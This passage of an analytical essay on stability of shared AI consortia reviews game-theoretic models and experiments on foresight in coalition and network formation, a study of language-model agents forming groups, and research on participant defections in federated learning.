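Joint action seems to make a similar difference in treaty models. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements—The Role of Foresight*, let countries foresee how others will react when one of them joins or leaves. The stable treaties can be much larger than in some earlier models, but they are not always efficient. A companion paper, *International environmental agreements: coordinated action under foresight*, lets groups of countries join or leave together, and its stable treaties are always efficient. (The earlier theorem about cautious defectors doesn't apply to the ten principals, because a member of a pair would lose by going alone.)

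The eight might not carry out their plan, however. They would have to give up a working safety project until the free riders agreed to return. If a serious accident could happen in the meantime, the free riders may doubt that the eight would take the risk. Two of the ten might also leave again after the reunion, especially if they expected the others to continue as a group of eight this time. Full cooperation is therefore stable if everyone expects free riding to end the project, and a group of eight is stable if everyone expects the remaining members to continue it.

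Being able to return can also make leaving safer. Suppose one of the eight leaves but can come back before anyone else follows. At worst, it returns and gets its 34 again, but it keeps 65.5 if one of the two principals already outside takes its place. That principal has a reason to join, because it would get 34 as a member and only 29.5 if the group fell to five. A rule that no leaver may return removes this option, but it also prevents all ten from reuniting. A consortium would probably want to take back a large state that had left, so a ban on return may not be credible. The ban is more realistic if the leaver has trained a rival AI and no longer needs the shared one.

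### Benefits that only members get

Unlike a stable climate, a shared AI can provide some benefits only to its owners. They can publish safety research and still restrict access to the model, as Forethought's consortium would for countries outside it. In the ten-principal model, these exclusive benefits are a fixed amount that every member of a joint project gets and leavers lose.

If the others carried on regardless, this benefit would have to be at least 31.5 to hold all ten together, because a leaver would get 81.5 instead of 50. With foresight, much less can be enough, but a larger benefit is not always better:

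| Extra benefit for each member | Stable sizes, up to ten | How many of ten stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 8 |

With a benefit of 5, each of the ten members gets 55. If one leaves, exits continue until seven are left, and the leaver ends with 51.5, so nobody leaves. With a benefit of 8, each of the ten gets 58, but a group of eight holds together, and a leaver can count on 65.5 from that group's work. The larger benefit makes membership more attractive, but it also makes free riding safer because a larger group stays together after a member leaves.

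## How far ahead do people and AI agents look?

In the ten-principal model, eight principals stay together only if each can foresee three exits. The first to leave is still better off after a second exit, with 39.5 instead of 34, and is worse off only after a third. Economists have tested in the laboratory how many moves ahead people look when they form and break up groups.

### Four players building a network

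Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, had 288 students at the University of Milan-Bicocca build networks in groups of four, starting with no links. At every stage, a computer picked one pair of players at random. The pair could form a link if both agreed, or either player could cut an existing one. Everyone knew what every possible network would pay. The game ended when nobody wanted further changes or, after the 25th stage, at random. Players were paid only for the final network, and each group played three times.

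The payoffs made the first link unattractive on its own, so myopic players would never form one. Farsighted players would form it anyway to reach a better network. That better network was different in each of the game's three versions. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of how often groups entered and left each network.

| Version | Network that farsighted players should reach | Plan that could tempt a player to leave it | Games that ended there | Games that ended with no links |
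|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all four linked to one another, with equal payoffs | none | 60% | 19% |
| Triangle | three linked to one another, the fourth alone | three moves, with help from a player who gains nothing by it | 54% | 22% |
| Line | a chain of four, in which the two at the ends earn more | two moves | 19% | 48% |

In the line version, suppose the players form the chain 1–2–3–4, where players 2 and 3 earn about half as much as the other two. Player 2 cuts its link with player 1, who then links up with player 4. The chain is now 2–3–4–1, and player 2 earns more at the end of it. But player 4 is now in the middle and can do the same by cutting its link with player 1. Player 1 then links up with player 2, which restores the original chain. A player who looks two moves ahead will cut the link, while one who looks four moves ahead has no reason to.

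The students behaved like players who look two moves ahead. Groups formed a line 42 times and broke it up 32 times, and 21 of those breaks fit the plan. Many groups then fell apart completely instead of forming a new line.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues rule out several other explanations. Resentment of unequal payoffs can't account for the difference, because the triangle also leaves one player with about half of what the others get, yet groups kept it about as often as the complete network. Joint defections can't account for it either, because no group of players could gain by leaving the line together, whereas three players could gain by leaving the triangle. A failure to coordinate was probably not the cause, because the students had less trouble reaching the line than staying in it.

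Individual choices show a similar limit. In the middle of the game, about 60% of the moves that changed a network made sense to a player looking one move ahead. Looking two moves ahead explains about 15 percentage points more, and looking three ahead adds about another 10. Longer plans add very little. These figures probably overstate foresight, because each longer horizon counts every move that a shorter one does, plus some that may fit by accident.

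The conclusion depended strongly on the choice of payoffs. *Myopic or Farsighted?*, an earlier version of the same study published by Kirchsteiger, Vannetelbosch and colleagues in 2011, reported support for farsighted stability and strongly rejected myopic behaviour. By then the researchers had run only the sessions with the complete network, which no chain of moves can undermine. They ran the sessions with the triangle and the line in 2012.

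### When a partner's next move is uncertain

Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, looked for networks that would be stable only if players looked ahead. They had 144 participants in Vienna play in groups of three, with new groups in each of 20 rounds. Each round lasted 30 seconds. Players could offer, accept or cut links at any moment, and they earned points every second, so losses on the way to a better network counted too.

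The participants played one of two games, which differed only in the payoffs when there were two links. The player with both links got the most in the "rich middle" game and the least in the "poor middle" game.

| Network | Payoffs, rich middle | Chance of lasting another second | Payoffs, poor middle | Chance of lasting another second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 30 each for the linked pair, 6 for the third | 68% | the same | 89% |
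| Two links | 32 in the middle, 17 each for the others | 45% | 18 in the middle, 24 each for the others | 52% |
| Three links | 22 each | 92% | 22 each | 79% |

In the rich middle game, a member of a linked pair can raise its payoff from 30 to 32 by also linking with the outsider. The other two would then link with each other to raise their payoffs from 17 to 22 each, which leaves the first mover with 22. The pair therefore stays as it is only if its members foresee that second link.

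In the poor middle game, player A in the complete network can raise its payoff from 22 to 24 by cutting its link with B. This leaves C in the middle with 18, and C gains by cutting a link too. A ends with 30 if C drops B, but with 6 if C drops A. The complete network is therefore stable only if players are cautious enough that a possible bad ending deters them, as in Chwe's largest consistent set.

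Both networks that depended on foresight were more likely than not to last another second, but were less durable than the networks that myopic players would also keep. Only 4% of the linked pairs in the rich middle game lasted at least 15 seconds, compared with 19% of the complete networks. With experience, the pair's probability of lasting another second rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten. The complete network's probability in the poor middle game rose from 74% to 82%, though that increase could be due to chance.

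Caution was also sensible in the poor middle game. When a group went from three links to two and then to one, the player who had made the first cut came out ahead in only 45% of cases. That player's average payoff across the two endings was 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 6 = 16.8, less than the 22 they gave up. The experiment therefore supports the view that likely bad endings deter people. It doesn't test the main complaint against Chwe's definition, that even a very unlikely bad ending counts as a deterrent. It also can't show how far ahead people look, because its stable networks are at most two moves apart.

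### Pairs, loyalty and resentment

*Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2025) reports an experiment on a three-player game with an empty core, the closest laboratory counterpart to A, B and C. More than 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. In the early rounds, players often tried to include all three, but others frequently rejected this. Coalition members mostly split the proceeds equally, and did so more often over time. This matches the stable set of even splits in the vote over computing time among P, Q and R. That set is stable with or without foresight, so the result doesn't show how far ahead the players looked. But the prevalence of pairs is discouraging for a three-way AI with an empty core.

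Other experiments on networks suggest that people look only a short way ahead. Carrillo and Gaduh (2021), in *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks*, found that participants mostly chose what was best for them immediately, although some were more sophisticated than others. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) note that in experiments on strategic reasoning more generally, people anticipate what others will do, but only to a limited depth.

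In *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Link Formation with Competition* (Comola and Fafchamps, 2015), 86% of games reached a stable outcome. When players made choices that cost them money, it was mostly because they overthought the problem or didn't want to link with someone who had been disloyal earlier.

Such grudges can end a cycle of defections even if nobody looks ahead. In *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022), agents never consider what others will do next, but an agent's value for a partner falls by one each time that partner abandons it. Suppose A and B share an AI and B leaves for C. A now values sharing an AI with B at 2 instead of 3. When C then leaves B for A, A gets 2 from sharing with C and would get no more by going back to B, so the cycle stops. Boehmer and colleagues prove that resentment always ends such cycles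 in two standard classes of hedonic games, provided that nobody joins a group that is worse for them than being alone.

### Models with a limited horizon

If people look two or three moves ahead, neither the core nor the farsighted stable set describes them well. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness*, developed a concept for players who foresee K moves. They later renamed it the horizon-K farsighted set, in *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*. A set of networks qualifies if it meets three conditions:

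- Deterrence: a player who considers leaving the set can foresee, within the horizon, an ending that makes the move not worthwhile.
- Access: from any network outside the set, players can get into it by a series of plans, each at most K moves long and each worthwhile for those who carry it out.
- Minimality: no smaller set inside it meets the other two conditions.

Such a set exists for every K, whereas a farsighted stable set may not exist. For K = 1, there is exactly one such set, and it contains the networks, and cycles of networks, that myopic players can't leave once they reach them. In a cycle, the players keep moving among the same few networks, as A, B and C do when they change partners.

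How much foresight players need depends on the game. *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2021) models criminals who form links with one another, and finds that with n criminals, looking n − 1 moves ahead is enough to single out the complete network. In research alliances between firms, by contrast, *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2021) finds that limited foresight changes the prediction. Fully farsighted firms would form two groups, with three quarters of the firms in the larger one. That network is not stable when firms have a limited horizon, but two groups of nearly equal size are, as long as firms look at least two moves ahead.

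A simpler version of the same idea shows how a limited horizon affects the ten principals. Suppose each member judges an exit by the payoff they would have after K exits, or when the exits stop if that happens first.

| Exits that each member foresees | Members who stay, out of ten | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 or more | 8 | 66 |

In larger populations, a group of 12 needs members who foresee four exits, and a group of 18 needs members who foresee six. If governments and firms looked no further ahead than the students in Milan, they probably couldn't sustain the large groups that full foresight supports. They may well look further ahead, since they have staff and time to think through the consequences, but they are also less certain of one another's payoffs than the students were.

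A longer horizon does not always make a principal more cautious. Suppose A considers leaving the three-way AI with B, follows the cycle among the pairs for a fixed number of moves, and judges its defection by its payoff at that point. If A looks one move ahead, it expects 3 and leaves. If it looks two moves ahead, it expects 0 and stays with its 1.5. At three moves it expects 2, and at four it expects 3, so it leaves in both cases. At five it expects 0 again and stays, so foresight helps the shared AI here only if A's horizon happens to end at a move that leaves A with 0.

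### Language-model agents

Principals may leave some of these decisions to AI agents, so the agents' foresight could matter too. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tests six agents, two each on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents form groups to answer questions that require mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent decides whether it would rather be in another group, and one agent can move. An episode ends when no agent wants to move. If that hasn't happened after 30 rounds, the episode ends and counts as unstable.

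The researchers ran 2,400 episodes in six conditions. When they simply asked the agents for their preferences, 41.8% of the episodes ended in a stable grouping. The share was 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the members' skills, the expected performance and the cost of coordination. With this more detailed prompt, the agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% when simply asked. The researchers conclude that consistent preferences matter more for stability than good judgement does.

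"Stable" here means that no single agent wants to switch groups while all the others stay where they are. The test doesn't cover several agents leaving together, as the core does, or how the rest would respond to a move. An agent that foresees five moves could therefore get the same score as one that foresees only one.

The figures have a further problem. The researchers define a group's value as the average of its best scores on the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, who share the value equally. With the published skill scores, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, while members of the best pair get 0.19 each and members of larger groups get less. An agent that followed the formula would therefore always work alone, and the only stable arrangement would be six separate agents.

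But in one of the paper's examples of a stable episode, an agent that was working alone joins two others, which cuts its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04 by the formula. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents for their preferences again, not by calculating payoffs. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents stopped asking to move, and it is weak evidence of whether their groups would survive an agent that pursued its own payoff.

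A better test of foresight would use payoffs like those in the line version of the Milan experiment, where players who look one, two or four moves ahead behave differently. It would also need to include newer models, which the researchers leave for future work.

### Participants who leave once they are satisfied

Some defectors have no reason to look ahead. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studies participants who train a model together, such as hospitals that want to predict the long-term effects of COVID-19. In each round, a server sends everyone the current model, each participant uses its own data to compute an improvement, and the server combines the improvements into a new model.

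Each participant wants a model whose error on its own data is below some threshold. Further improvement doesn't benefit it, and every extra round requires more computing and communication. So it leaves permanently as soon as the current model is good enough for its own patients, and the server can't take back the participant's copy. Foresight wouldn't change this decision, because what later happens to the joint model doesn't affect a participant that has left.

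Those who remain can lose a lot. Han and colleagues give an example of two participants whose data a single model could classify perfectly. Each could also use a simpler rule that classifies its own data perfectly but would get 20% of the other's wrong. If one leaves early, training may settle on the rule that suits the other, with an average error of 10%.

They also simulated exits during training on a standard set of images, with very different data for each participant. Average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and fell to about 22% after 500 iterations. The simulated participants followed the exit rule exactly and the model was small, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real projects.

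Exits do no harm if the shared model already satisfies everyone when the first participant leaves. They do the most harm when a participant takes away data that nobody else has. Han and colleagues add that the remaining participants may have to work harder to replace the lost data, which could discourage them from continuing. Their formal model leaves out this second reason for leaving, which could turn one exit into a chain.

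Han and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADA-GD, that prevents participants from being satisfied too early. When one is close to its threshold, the server uses that participant's gradient, which shows how changes to the model would affect its error. The server then adjusts the update from the others so that the model improves for them without giving the nearly satisfied participant a reason to leave. Han and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training reaches a model that is good for everyone and nobody leaves on the way. An earlier algorithm, MW-FED, also slows progress for participants near their targets, but it has no such guarantee when participants' data differ.

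Participants could instead split up and train separate models, as in the 2026 work on clustered federated learning. That may suit principals with conflicting aims better, because ADA-GD's guarantee holds only if a single model can satisfy everyone. ADA-GD also relies on each participant to report its own error to the server, and a participant who wanted to leave early would have a reason to misreport it.
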